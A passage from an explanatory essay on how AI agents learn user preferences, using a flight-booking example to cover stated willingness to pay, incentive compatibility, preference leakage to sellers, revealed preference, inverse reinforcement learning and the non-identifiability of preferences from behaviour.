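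The scoring is also strict. A sweater almost identical to the target counts as a failure, although a real shopper might be just as happy with it, so the 27.6% is a poor guide to how often an agent would disappoint real customers. The fall from 94.3% is better evidence, because it shows that the model could find the right item once it had the user's preferences.

CoShop also leaves out the problem Slovic describes. Its users have a fixed target from the start, so they discover their preferences during the conversation. If real shoppers instead construct theirs, there may be no right answer for the agent to find.

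### What the user leaves out

Even people who know what they want leave most of it unsaid. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish two reasons why an agent may get someone's preferences wrong. The person may be unable to state them fully, since nobody could realistically rank everything on Netflix, or the agent may misread what the person did state. They expect better models to misread less, but the limits on what people can express may persist. They also expect the difficulty to vary by task. Someone selling a house mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about dozens of features.

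An incomplete statement does the most harm when the agent treats it as complete. If the traveller mentions price and hours but not legroom, such an agent gives legroom no weight. But the omission is usually only weak evidence that legroom doesn't matter to the traveller. Suppose half of all travellers care about legroom, and four in ten of those would mention it without prompting. When a traveller doesn't mention it, the probability that they care falls from 50% to 37.5%. If one in ten of those who care would mention it, the probability falls only to about 47%.

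GPT-5.2 came close to this mistake in CoShop. It ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, then searched extensively based on the little it had learned. In a fifth of its questions, it asked users to confirm things they had already said clearly. Some agents go further and let one stated priority override all the others.

Delegation would be pointless if users had to state every preference. A language model can infer some of the unstated ones, as the one that ranked tasks on Prolific did. This works well for common preferences, such as not wanting to land at four in the morning, but badly for unusual ones, which the model is least likely to predict. The agent can reduce the risk by telling the traveller what it has assumed before it books.

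### Answers with nothing at stake

People also tend to overstate what they would pay. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) defines hypothetical bias as the difference between the price people give when asked hypothetically and the price they would really pay. Across 28 studies that measured both in the same way, the median ratio of stated to real payments was 1.35, and some ratios were far higher.

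If that median applied to flights, a traveller who said they would pay £60 to save four hours would really pay about £44. The agent would use the stated figure to set *w* at £15 and book B, but the traveller's real *w* is about £11, which makes A the best flight. Here the mistake costs the traveller only about £6, because A and B are nearly tied when *w* is £11.

Instead of asking the traveller for a figure, the agent could show them imaginary flights at various prices and work out *w* from the ones they pick. The 28 studies suggested that choice questions reduce the bias. But Schmidt and Bijmolt pooled 115 estimates from 77 studies and found the opposite. According to *Quick but not dirty*, a summary from Schmidt's institute, the Marketing Center, indirect methods overstated real willingness to pay by 10 percentage points more than direct questions did. An agent that relies on hypothetical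 choices may therefore get answers that are consistent but too high.

The agent could scale every stated amount down by the average bias, but the bias varies so much between studies that the result might be badly wrong for a particular traveller. It can also ask just before booking rather than in a sign-up questionnaire, which commits the traveller to nothing. The question is less hypothetical then, because the agent is about to spend the traveller's money.

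### Answers that affect what people get

When an agent acts on a user's answer, the user may gain by giving a false one. A user has little reason to mislead an agent that works only for them and tries to please them, but may have a reason if the agent serves several people. Suppose two colleagues have to fly together, and they value an hour at £5 and £15. The agent averages these values to get £10 and books A. If the second colleague claims £25, the average rises to £15 and the agent books B, which is £10 better for the second colleague and £30 worse for the first.

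When an agent bases each question on earlier answers, the user may be tempted in another way to answer untruthfully. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) describes an experimenter, Alice, who wants to know how much Bob values a coin toss that pays him $1 or nothing. She offers him a small sum instead and keeps raising it until he accepts. She then picks one of her offers at random and gives him whichever he chose in that round, the sum or the coin toss.

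Suppose the lottery is worth 50 cents to Bob and Alice raises her offer in steps of 10 cents. If he answers honestly, he turns down five offers and accepts 60 cents, for an average payoff of about 51.7 cents per offer. If he holds out until 80 cents, his average is about 53.8 cents. By pretending to like the lottery more than he does, he gets Alice to make better offers.

A method is incentive compatible if people can't gain by answering untruthfully. Lichtenstein and Slovic used such a method in their cash experiment. A student named a selling price for a bet, and a roulette wheel determined the buyer's offer. If the offer matched or beat the price, the student sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, the student played the bet. The price affected whether the student sold, but not how much the buyer paid, so asking for more than the bet was worth to them could only lose the student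 a good sale, and asking for less could only force a bad one.

Echenique and Prasad show two ways Alice can learn Bob's true value even when he has a reason to lie. Under fairly mild assumptions, she can predict how much he will exaggerate and correct for it. Alternatively, she can make his payment depend only on his final decision, in a way that removes the gain from lying. She can then halve the range of possible values with each question, so about seven questions are enough to find his value to within a cent.

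Getting honest answers can take many more questions when preferences are complicated. Echenique and Prasad's method for a broad class of preferences may need a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of things to be learned. They need far fewer to learn what probabilities someone gives to *n* possible events. That number grows only slightly faster than *n* to the power 1.5, which is not much faster than for a fast method that ignores the incentive to lie.

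Even a perfect payment rule can only give people a reason to answer honestly. Most of the students who played for cash named prices that contradicted their own choices, even though they had every reason to name their true prices.

### What a shopping agent reveals to sellers

An accurate answer can hurt the user if a seller learns it. For a traveller who values an hour at £25, C is £30 better than B. If the airline selling C knew this, it could charge almost £30 more and still make the sale.

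Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, tested whether a seller could infer a customer's willingness to pay from a conversation with the customer's agent. A buyer agent discussed wireless headphones with a seller agent that had five options in stock, priced from about $50 to $400. In half of the 720 trials, the buyer agent had a verbal profile of its customer, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or a serious audiophile. In the other half, it had only a maximum budget in dollars and strict instructions to keep it secret. A separate AI model then read each conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay.

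The researchers compared these estimates with the true figures, which ranged from $50 to $500. They measured the slope, or how many dollars the estimate rose for each extra dollar the customer was willing to pay. A slope of 1 means the estimates rose dollar for dollar with the true figures, and a slope of 0 means the estimates didn't change as the true figures rose.

| What the buyer agent had | What the second model read | Slope |
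|---|---|---|
| Verbal profile | Full conversation | 1.00 |
| Verbal profile | Conversation without personal details | 0.93 |
| Profile without words about money | Full conversation | 0.85 |
| Confidential budget in dollars | Full conversation | 0.21 |

With verbal profiles, the average estimate rose from $88 for the student to $510 for the audiophile. With secret budgets, it rose only from $111 to $222 over the same range. Individual estimates were less accurate than a slope of 1.00 might suggest. Even with verbal profiles, only 58% were within 25% of the true figure.

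Deleting the customer's job, hobbies and possessions from the conversations made little difference, because the agent's behaviour still revealed information about the customer. The student's agent asked whether a better pair was worth another $40. The audiophile's agent asked about technical specifications and didn't object to a price of $400. Alavi and Nozari use the term role coherence for the agent's tendency to shop as the person in the profile would, and they call the result preference leakage. Instructing the agent to keep secrets is unlikely to prevent this leakage, because the seller can learn from the agent's behaviour without being told a secret.

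The study has two main weaknesses. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the buyer, the seller and the reader, and a model may be unusually good at interpreting its own behaviour. The researchers also decided what each imaginary customer would pay, so the slope shows how well the reader recovered the researchers' idea of a typical student or audiophile. A real student might be willing to spend $300. At the $300 level, three different profiles led to average estimates of $290, $386 and $480. The seller also never raised its prices in the experiment, so the study doesn't show how much the leak would cost a customer.

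Alavi and Nozari suggest three defences, none of which they tested. An intermediary could turn the profile into a generic request before the seller sees it, the agent could vary the profile it presents between sessions, or a service could combine many buyers so that no seller can link a conversation to a particular person. All three sacrifice some personalisation or consistency. When prices are public, an agent can simply collect the fares for A, B and C and compare them without telling any airline what an hour is worth to the traveller.

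## Inferring preferences from choices

An agent that has watched a traveller book flights may not need to ask what an hour is worth to them. Someone who chose flight C at £210 over flight A at £90 paid £120 more to save eight hours. Economists call this approach revealed preference and have used it since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed describing consumers by what they buy.

### Purchases that fit a utility function

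If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another costs no more, they reveal that they like the first at least as much. If the other basket is cheaper, they reveal that they like the first more. The basic test of consistency is the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). A shopper fails it if a chain of purchases shows that they like one basket at least as much as another, but a further purchase shows that they like the second more.

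Here are two shoppers who each spend £10 a week on coffee and sandwiches.

| Week | Coffee | Sandwich | Consistent shopper | Inconsistent shopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 coffees, 4 sandwiches | 2 coffees, 4 sandwiches |
| 2 | £2 | £1 | 1 coffee, 8 sandwiches | 4 coffees, 2 sandwiches |

The consistent shopper's first basket would have cost only £8 in week 2, so they must like the second basket more. Their earlier purchase doesn't contradict this, because the second basket would have cost £17 in week 1. The inconsistent shopper bought each basket in a week when the other cost £8. In week 1, they could have bought everything in their second basket plus another sandwich for the same £10.

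If more food is always better, no utility function fits the second shopper's purchases. Without that condition, a function that gives every basket the same number would fit any purchases, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*.

Afriat's theorem, from 1967, states that passing the test is also sufficient. If a shopper's purchases satisfy GARP, there is a continuous utility function, increasing in every good, that they could have been maximising. To find one, look for a number *u* and a positive weight λ for each purchase, such that for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*

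*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + λₜ × (cost of basket *s* at the prices of *t* − cost of basket *t* at the prices of *t*)

For the consistent shopper, we can set both weights to 1 and *u*₁ to 0. The two conditions then require *u*₂ to be at most 7 and at least 2, so *u*₂ = 3 satisfies both. For the inconsistent shopper, *u*₁ would have to be less than *u*₂ and *u*₂ less than *u*₁, which is impossible. A computer can check these conditions quickly even for a long list of purchases, because they are all linear inequalities.

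Any value from 2 to 7 would have fitted the consistent shopper's choices equally well, so choices alone may not determine what someone wants. Chen and Kılınç-Karzan (2021) note in *Online Convex Optimization Perspective for Learning from Dynamically Revealed Preferences* that a utility function may explain every past purchase and still predict the next one badly.

Real shoppers also make mistakes. A common measure of how badly someone fails the test is the critical cost efficiency index, which *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) describes as the amount by which budgets must change to remove every violation. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. The inconsistent shopper above scores 0.8, because they could have done as well while spending 20% less. But an agent can't work out from this score which utility function to use for someone who makes mistakes.

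### Allowing for mistakes

Interpreted strictly, one booking of C proves that an hour is worth at least £17.50 to the traveller. But travellers misread timetables and overlook cheaper fares, so the agent uses the Boltzmann model again. Written out in full, it is

P(option) = exp(β × utility of the option) / Σ exp(β × utility of each available option)

where the sum runs over everything the person could have chosen. With β = 0.05 per pound, an option that is £20 better than another is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, and one that is £80 better is 55 times as likely.

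Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form. If the agent knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average, the Boltzmann model is the one that fits this knowledge with the fewest additional assumptions.

Suppose the agent starts with equal probabilities for the three values of *w*, and sees the traveller pick C from the three flights.

| Worth of an hour | Chance of picking A | Chance of picking B | Chance of picking C | Probability after seeing C |
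|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | 81% | 18% | 1% | 1% |
| £15 | 27% | 45% | 27% | 25% |
| £25 | 1% | 18% | 81% | 74% |

The last column is the chance of picking C in each row divided by the total for the three rows. The average *w* is now about £22, so the agent would book C next time. The agent still gives a one-in-four chance that *w* is £15, because a traveller with that value loses only £10 by taking C instead of B. If the traveller picks C again from the same three flights, the probability that *w* is £25 rises to 90%.

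### From single choices to sequences

Some choices make sense only as steps towards something later. Suppose the traveller has to buy each leg separately. They can fly to a northern hub for £60 or a southern hub for £40, and both flights take two hours. From the northern hub, a one-hour connection costs £150. The only connection from the southern hub takes nine hours and costs £50. The northern route is therefore C in two parts, and the southern route is A. If the traveller chooses the northern hub, they seem to waste £20 when the first flight is considered alone, but that flight gives them access to the faster connection.

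In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, which scores each step, and learns behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first widely used methods for doing this.

Their basic method needs a model of the environment (the possible situations, the actions available in each and where those actions lead) and a record of what the person does in every situation. It assumes the person always acts optimally. The value of an action is the reward for that step plus the rewards from the best actions afterwards. In the example, the northern hub has a value of −210 − 3*w* and the southern hub −90 − 11*w*. The traveller chose north, so the first value must be at least as large as the second, which means *w* is at least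 15.

Each situation adds inequalities like this one, and any reward function that satisfies them all explains the behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them, because it makes every action equally good. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) describes Ng and Russell's remedy, which is to choose the single reward function with the largest gap between the best action and the second best. In the example, the gap is 8*w* − 120, which grows with *w*, so maximising the gap alone would return whatever upper limit the designer had set for *w*, whether £25 or £40.

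The method in Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) returns probabilities for many reward functions instead. It also needs a model of the environment, but the record of behaviour can be incomplete and contain mistakes. The designer supplies a prior over reward functions and a number that plays the role of β. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its value), which is the Boltzmann model with the value of an action in place of the utility of an option. If the three values of *w* start out equally likely, observing a choice of the northern hub changes their probabilities to about 1%, 33% and 65%.

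Real problems have too many possible reward functions to list, so the program starts from a random one and repeatedly tries a small change to it. Each time, it computes the best behaviour under the changed function, then accepts or rejects the change according to how well each version fits the prior and the observed actions. Over time, it visits reward functions roughly in proportion to their posterior probabilities.

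Ramachandran and Amir also proved that an agent can minimise its expected loss by planning with the average of these reward functions. The flight agent uses the same shortcut when it books according to the average *w*. In tests on random environments with up to 1,000 situations, their method recovered rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's and led to better behaviour. The tests simulated people with programs that acted almost optimally.

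Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis treat β as another unknown and estimate it along with the rewards, rather than choosing it in advance. In their experiments, the agent often served the demonstrator's preferences better than the demonstrator had. This is a good reason to learn preferences instead of copying behaviour, since an agent that copies a user also copies their mistakes.

### Learning what taxi drivers want

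The maximum-entropy method assigns probabilities to whole sequences of actions instead of single actions. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied it to routes driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The inputs were these routes, a map with over 300,000 road segments and a description of each segment. Each route had 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns.

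The method assigns probabilities to routes so that their average features match those of the real trips. Many sets of probabilities do this, so the method uses the one with the highest entropy, which adds the fewest further assumptions. The probability of a route is then proportional to exp(total reward of the route).

The program starts with a guess at the rewards and calculates how many miles of each road type and how many turns of each kind those rewards predict. If the drivers used more motorway than predicted, it raises the reward for motorway miles. It repeats this until the predicted and observed features match. The output is one weight per feature and a probability for every route.

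The maximum-entropy method differs from applying the Boltzmann model at each junction. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first road. Applying the Boltzmann model at each junction gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, while the maximum-entropy method gives each route one third.

Ziebart and colleagues trained the models on a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403. They gave each model a trip's start and end points and had it predict the route.

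| Method | Share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Assume drivers take the fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Learn rewards, choose at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Learn rewards, maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Most of the improvement came from learning the drivers' preferences at all, and the choice between the two learning methods mattered less. The designer's assumption that drivers want the fastest route was a fairly good starting point. The learned weights describe the 25 drivers as a group, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would learn one driver's dislike of a particular kind of road.

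### What else counts as a choice

People reveal preferences in many ways besides buying things and choosing routes. Jeon and colleagues' general formula, reward-rational choice, covers many of them. To use it, a designer has to specify what options the person had and what each option would mean for the agent's behaviour. The second part is called grounding. The formula is

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × expected reward of the behaviour that the choice stands for)

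Applied to the flight agent, it gives readings like these.

| What the traveller does | What they could have done | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Books C | Book A or B | Flying on C |
| Changes the agent's draft from a 6 am to a 9 am departure | Make another change, or none | The draft trip with a later departure |
| Stops the agent as it is booking A | Let it continue | No booking yet |
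| Says "Keep it under ten hours" | Give another instruction | Flying on B or C |

Stopping the agent is evidence against A, because the traveller could have let the booking go through. If the agent learns why the traveller objected, it shouldn't make the same mistake on the next trip.

The same formula applies to spoken answers. Suppose the traveller could have said either "Keep it under £150", which allows A and B, or "Keep it under ten hours", which allows B and C. Taken literally, the second instruction gives the agent no reason to choose C over B. But a traveller who valued an hour at £5 would probably have given the first. Assume the agent starts with equal probabilities for the three values of *w* and treats each instruction as an even chance of the two flights it allows. After hearing "Keep it under ten hours", it gives the three values probabilities of about 8%, 33% and 59%. The average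 value of *w* is then about £20, so the agent books C.

The agent often has to guess which options the person had, and can guess wrong. If A had sold out before the traveller booked C, the probabilities should be 6%, 30% and 64% instead of 1%, 25% and 74%. If C was the only flight left, the booking shows almost nothing about *w*. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) studies this problem with simulated people who can't do everything they would like, such as someone steering around lava who can see only a short distance ahead. Standard Bayesian methods assume that people could have given any demonstration, so an agent using them can mistake a limitation for a preference. The paper proposes erring towards assuming too few options.

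The way someone chooses to give feedback can also be informative. In *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, Milli (2022) observes that a person who switches a robot off could have corrected it instead, which suggests that the robot was about to do something seriously wrong. People may also exaggerate their behaviour to teach an agent. Milli proved that it is safer for the agent to assume that people are simply pursuing what they want than to try to allow for this exaggeration, and experiments with human data supported this.

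The state of a room can also be evidence about the person who has been using it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. Its owner, Alice, forgets to tell it not to break the vase. But Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is intact, so she has probably been taking care to avoid it.

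The algorithm considers what Alice could have been doing before the robot arrived. For each possible reward function, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that would have left the room as it is now, then looks for the reward function that makes the present state most likely. The robot combines this reward function with its instructions. In small simulated worlds, the robot avoided the vase, and it picked apples without being told to because it had found some already in a basket. Two cautious methods that penalise changes to the room also protected the vase but left the apples on the trees.

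The algorithm failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase would have been intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing from seeing it intact and broke it. The method also needs a complete model of how the room works. A follow-up, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), replaces the full sum over possible histories with histories simulated backwards from the present, but concludes that the state of a room can't replace all other information about rewards.

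### A system that watches a computer

Language models can interpret behaviour that isn't a choice from a clear list of options. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built a system that reads a user's emails or screenshots and writes statements about them in plain English, each with a confidence score from 1 to 10. As new evidence arrives, it looks up related statements and revises them. When one of the researchers kept looking at ice cream recipes while writing, the system recorded this with a confidence of 6. In the paper's example, the user then sends a recipe to a colleague during a meeting, and the system raises its confidence to 10 that ice cream recipes regularly distract the user.

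In the first test, 18 people gave the system their last 200 emails and judged a sample of its statements. They rated 76% of the sample as accurate, including every one with a confidence of 10. From one person's food delivery emails, the system concluded that they valued convenience and would pay for it. A flight agent could use this as evidence of a high *w*, though it would still have to turn that conclusion into a number.

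The confidence scores are less impressive than the accuracy. Shaikh and colleagues measured them with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the truth, so lower is better. The system scored 0.17, slightly better than the score of about 0.18 it would have got by giving every statement a confidence of 76%. In a second test, the system watched five people's screens over five days, and 79% of its statements were accurate. Its Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every statement a confidence of 50%. Most of the error came from too little confidence, so an agent using these scores would ask unnecessary questions more often than it would act rashly.

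These percentages measure whether people agreed with descriptions of themselves, and many of the statements were facts about their work. They don't show how often an agent would choose the right flight. The participants in the second test were acquaintances of the researchers or friends of acquaintances. The system ran on Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 VL, which are far behind current models, so a system built today could probably be more accurate.

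Some errors would remain even with a better model. The system attributed an interest to one participant because of a phishing email. Receiving an email isn't a choice, so the agent has to separate what the user did from what other people sent. Some participants also found that the system gave too much weight to one hobby or a recent purchase, and one said the emails in that account didn't represent their life.

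### Effort and stakes

Inferring preferences requires almost no effort from users. The taxi drivers produced over 100,000 miles of evidence by doing their normal work. But inference can intrude on users' privacy. In Shaikh and colleagues' email test, participants flagged 7 of 180 statements as violations of their privacy, and a participant in the screen test said they would never have installed the system if they hadn't known and trusted the researcher.

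Choices also avoid the hypothetical bias of stated prices, since a traveller who books C instead of B really pays another £70. This advantage is much weaker for clicks and likes, which take very little effort. Milli therefore treats them as noisy evidence of what Twitter users value, and uses a rarer and clearer signal, a request not to see something again, to learn how much weight to give them. When the agent decides which options to show, the user's choices also partly reflect the agent's decisions.

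Important choices are often rare. After one booking of C, the flight agent assigns a 74% probability to £25 an hour. A second booking would raise this to 90%, but a user who flies once a year won't make one for another twelve months. If the agent asks whether they prefer C to B and they say yes, the probability rises to about 86% straight away.

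## Why choices alone do not determine preferences

An agent that has seen a traveller book flight C every month for years still faces two problems in inferring the traveller's preferences. First, several utility functions may predict the same bookings, even when the agent knows exactly how the traveller turns preferences into choices. Second, the agent usually doesn't know how the traveller does this. The traveller may have taken C because they value their time, because an employer was paying, or because C was the first result on the page.

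### When the choice model is right

Suppose the traveller always takes the best flight, and the agent knows this. However often they book C, the agent learns only that *w* is at least 17.5, so it can't tell someone who values an hour at £18 from someone who values it at £100. In technical terms, *w* is only partially identifiable.

This ambiguity is often harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that it causes no trouble if every function that fits the evidence leads to the same decision. An agent that will only choose among A, B and C can use any *w* above 17.5. But if an airline adds a one-hour flight for £300, the agent cannot tell whether to choose it over C, because the flight is better only for travellers who value an hour at more than £45.

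Mistakes can make preferences easier to learn. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 0.05, a traveller who values an hour at £18 takes C 45% of the time, and one who values it at £100 takes C almost always, so the agent could work out *w* from the frequencies. Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for comparisons. If people make mistakes in the way the Boltzmann model assumes, an agent with unlimited comparisons can learn how much better one option is than another, whereas from error-free comparisons it can learn only which is better. They add that this depends heavily on the mistakes having exactly that form.

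Some ambiguity remains even then, if outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a traveller treats one airline's flights as £10 worse than a punctual rival's, and the airline runs badly late one time in ten. The traveller may hate delays enough to pay £100 to avoid one, or may not mind delays but dislike the seats enough to pay £10 to avoid them. The average loss is £10 a flight in both cases, so the bookings are the same. If the airline starts running late half the time, the loss rises to £50 a flight for a traveller who hates delays but stays at £10 for one who dislikes the seats. An agent that had inferred the wrong explanation would have booked correctly before the change, but could book wrongly after it.

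Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the chances of different outcomes change in enough situations, a reward function can fit the old behaviour perfectly and still be almost anything in the new situations. They suggest collecting data from several environments. In the example, bookings from a season with few delays and a season with many would show what the traveller dislikes.

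### Three explanations of one booking

An agent that doesn't know how the traveller chooses must infer that too. Suppose it sees one booking of C and considers the three explanations above. It starts with equal probabilities for *w* = 5, 15 and 25, and uses β = 0.05 whenever the traveller is actually comparing flights.

| Explanation | Chance of booking C | Average *w* after the booking | Flight to book when the traveller pays |
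|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller paid and compared the flights | 36% | £22.20 | C |
| An employer paid, so only the hours mattered | 87% | £16.30 | B |
| The traveller clicked the first result, which was C | 100% | £15.00 | B |

If the designer gives the three explanations equal prior probabilities, the overall average is about £16.70 and the agent books B. If the designer instead gives 90% to the explanation that the traveller paid and compared, and 5% to each of the others, the average is about £20.80 and the agent books C.

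More bookings of the same kind don't settle why the traveller chose C. Suppose they take C ten times from the same page, always for the same reason. With the 90% prior, the probability that they were paying and comparing falls to 78% after one booking and 31% after ten, because a traveller who compares flights would sometimes have picked B. After ten bookings, the most likely explanation is that they click whatever comes first. The agent needs different evidence, such as bookings for private trips or from pages that list C last.

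### Behaviour as a reward and a planner

Different evidence can distinguish the three explanations here because they predict different behaviour in some situations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some other explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so observing behaviour cannot distinguish them.

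The argument starts with an agent that already knows the person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. The policy comes from a reward function and a planner, neither of which the agent can see. The planner turns any reward function into a policy. It is a choice model in its most general form, and it includes all of the person's good sense, biases and blunders. A reward function and a planner are compatible with the person's behaviour if the planner produces exactly the observed policy when given that reward function.

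Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Any reward function fits the observed behaviour perfectly if it is paired with a planner that produces the observed policy regardless of the reward function. For example, the traveller might love long layovers and book C purely out of habit.

Three pairs are especially simple, and each fits any behaviour whatever.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the traveller |
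|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever the traveller does, 0 for anything else | Every booking was ideal |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever the traveller does, 0 for anything else | Every booking was the worst possible |
| Ignores rewards and produces the observed policy | 0 for everything | The traveller wants nothing |

An anti-rational reading like the one in the middle row is also possible for ordinary utility functions. A traveller with *w* = 25 who always takes the best flight takes C, and so does a traveller with exactly the opposite utilities who always takes the worst. An agent that believed the second explanation would book A to help, and the real traveller would lose £80 of utility.

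Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem to show how large the agent's regret can be. Whatever the agent does, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour makes its regret at least half of the largest possible regret.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Theorems like this one are common in machine learning, and researchers usually get around them by favoring simple explanations. For example, a thousand past sunrises are consistent with the theory that the sun will stop rising tomorrow, but that theory is more complicated than the theory that it will keep rising. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this approach fails for preferences. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

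Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so any compatible pair contains all the information in the policy and cannot be much simpler than it. The three pairs in the table consist of the policy plus a few lines of code, so they are among the simplest compatible pairs. An agent that prefers simple explanations would therefore favour these absurd ones.

A reasonable pair, which agrees with human judgement about what the person wants and when they slip up, is probably longer because it has to include information that isn't in the policy. It has to specify how strong each bias is, including how that strength varies. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair also has to settle what counts as a slip, and people disagree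 about that, between cultures and even with themselves on different occasions.

Armstrong and Mindermann present their claim about the length of reasonable pairs as a conjecture. They prove the rest for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Even without the conjecture, you can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite, because reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and lengthens the program by little more than two minus signs. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't help.

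The missing information has to come from what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, such as which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. No observation of the person could supply these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

### How much has to be assumed

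People regularly work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to people too, so people must do this using shared assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone.

It seems right to assume that people mostly try to get what they want and often succeed, and any sensible designer would do so. This rules out the anti-rational traveller, who always picks what they least want, and makes the result less alarming. More ordinary cases are harder. If a traveller takes an eleven-hour flight to save £120 and arrives exhausted, they may have made a mistake, or the saving may have been worth it to them. Two designers who both think people are fairly rational could disagree about which is true, and every booking would fit both answers.

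Asking the traveller helps, but the agent still needs assumptions. Under the theorem, an answer is another action, and an anti-rational traveller would say the opposite of what they wanted. Taking answers as mostly sincere is a normative assumption, though one of the safest available.

It might also help to know how a person reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that only one unlikely hand can beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. These opposite goals lead to the same action. An observer who could see whether Alice was reasoning about the cards or about Bob's manner could tell which goal she had. But the observer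 would need to know which parts of her thinking were about the cards, and that is harder to read from a brain than from a program with descriptive variable names.

Another approach is to assume a little about the planner and learn the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann thought it promising to start by assuming that a person is roughly rational apart from random mistakes, then let the model adapt to systematic ones. Progress has been modest. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour across similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

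### Donuts and the vegetarian cafe

A designer can instead supply a list of likely mistakes and let the agent work out which ones a person makes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for simulated people looking for lunch on a small grid of streets. These people can have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop is open. They can also discount hyperbolically, dividing the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, which makes their preferences inconsistent over time. If *k* is 1 and each step is a day, such a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

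Alice sets off for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route but stops at a donut store on the way. The agent infers that she prefers the cafe and failed to foresee the temptation. If she had simply wanted donuts, she could have gone to another branch of the same store that was closer to where she started. The agent can also infer that the cafe is worth more to her than the donuts, or she wouldn't have set off for it, but not so much more that she could walk past the store. Beth has similar tastes but knows the donuts would tempt her, so she takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids them.

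In the most telling test, one person makes three trips, eating donuts on two and taking the long way round to the cafe on the other. A model that allows only for random mistakes infers that this person prefers donuts. The model that allows for temptation gives a 59% probability that they prefer the cafe. When Evans and colleagues showed the same trips to 50 people, 54% said the person preferred the cafe. The researchers read this as support for the temptation model, but 54% is barely more than half, so the result shows little more than that people don't simply count choices.

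Their other experiments give clearer results. They told 120 people that the walker knew the area, and showed them earlier trips that suggested a taste for the cafe. This group rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Another 71 people saw one of the routes without this background and wrote their own explanations. This second group more often suggested a false belief, such as not knowing that the nearer branch was open, or a simple liking for one branch over the other. So what people infer from a route depends a good deal on what they already know about the walker.

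Evans and colleagues judged their model by whether it agreed with people, and they list finding a better standard as a priority. The model also makes a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, that what Alice wants from a distance is her real preference and what she wants at the door of the store is a lapse. Another designer could assume that she likes cafes when far away and donuts when near, and that she got what she wanted each time.

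*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) applies the same idea to language models playing games about shared resources. It estimates each language model's preferences together with its flaws in decision-making, such as looking only one round ahead or repeating its last move. This predicted new choices better than assuming perfect planning did, and estimates from one game had some success in predicting behaviour in others.

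Good predictions can't show that the inferred preferences are right, because a reversed reward function with a reversed planner would predict equally well. But in this study, unlike in studies of people, the researchers could compare the inferred preferences with priorities they had instructed each language model to hold. The two broadly matched, with some exceptions. This is a reasonable sign that a short list of mistakes can be enough to infer preferences from choices, at least for subjects whose mistakes resemble those on the list.

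### Small errors in the choice model

Most agents assume one choice model, usually the Boltzmann model, rather than considering a list of mistakes the user might make. Any real person departs from that model in some way.

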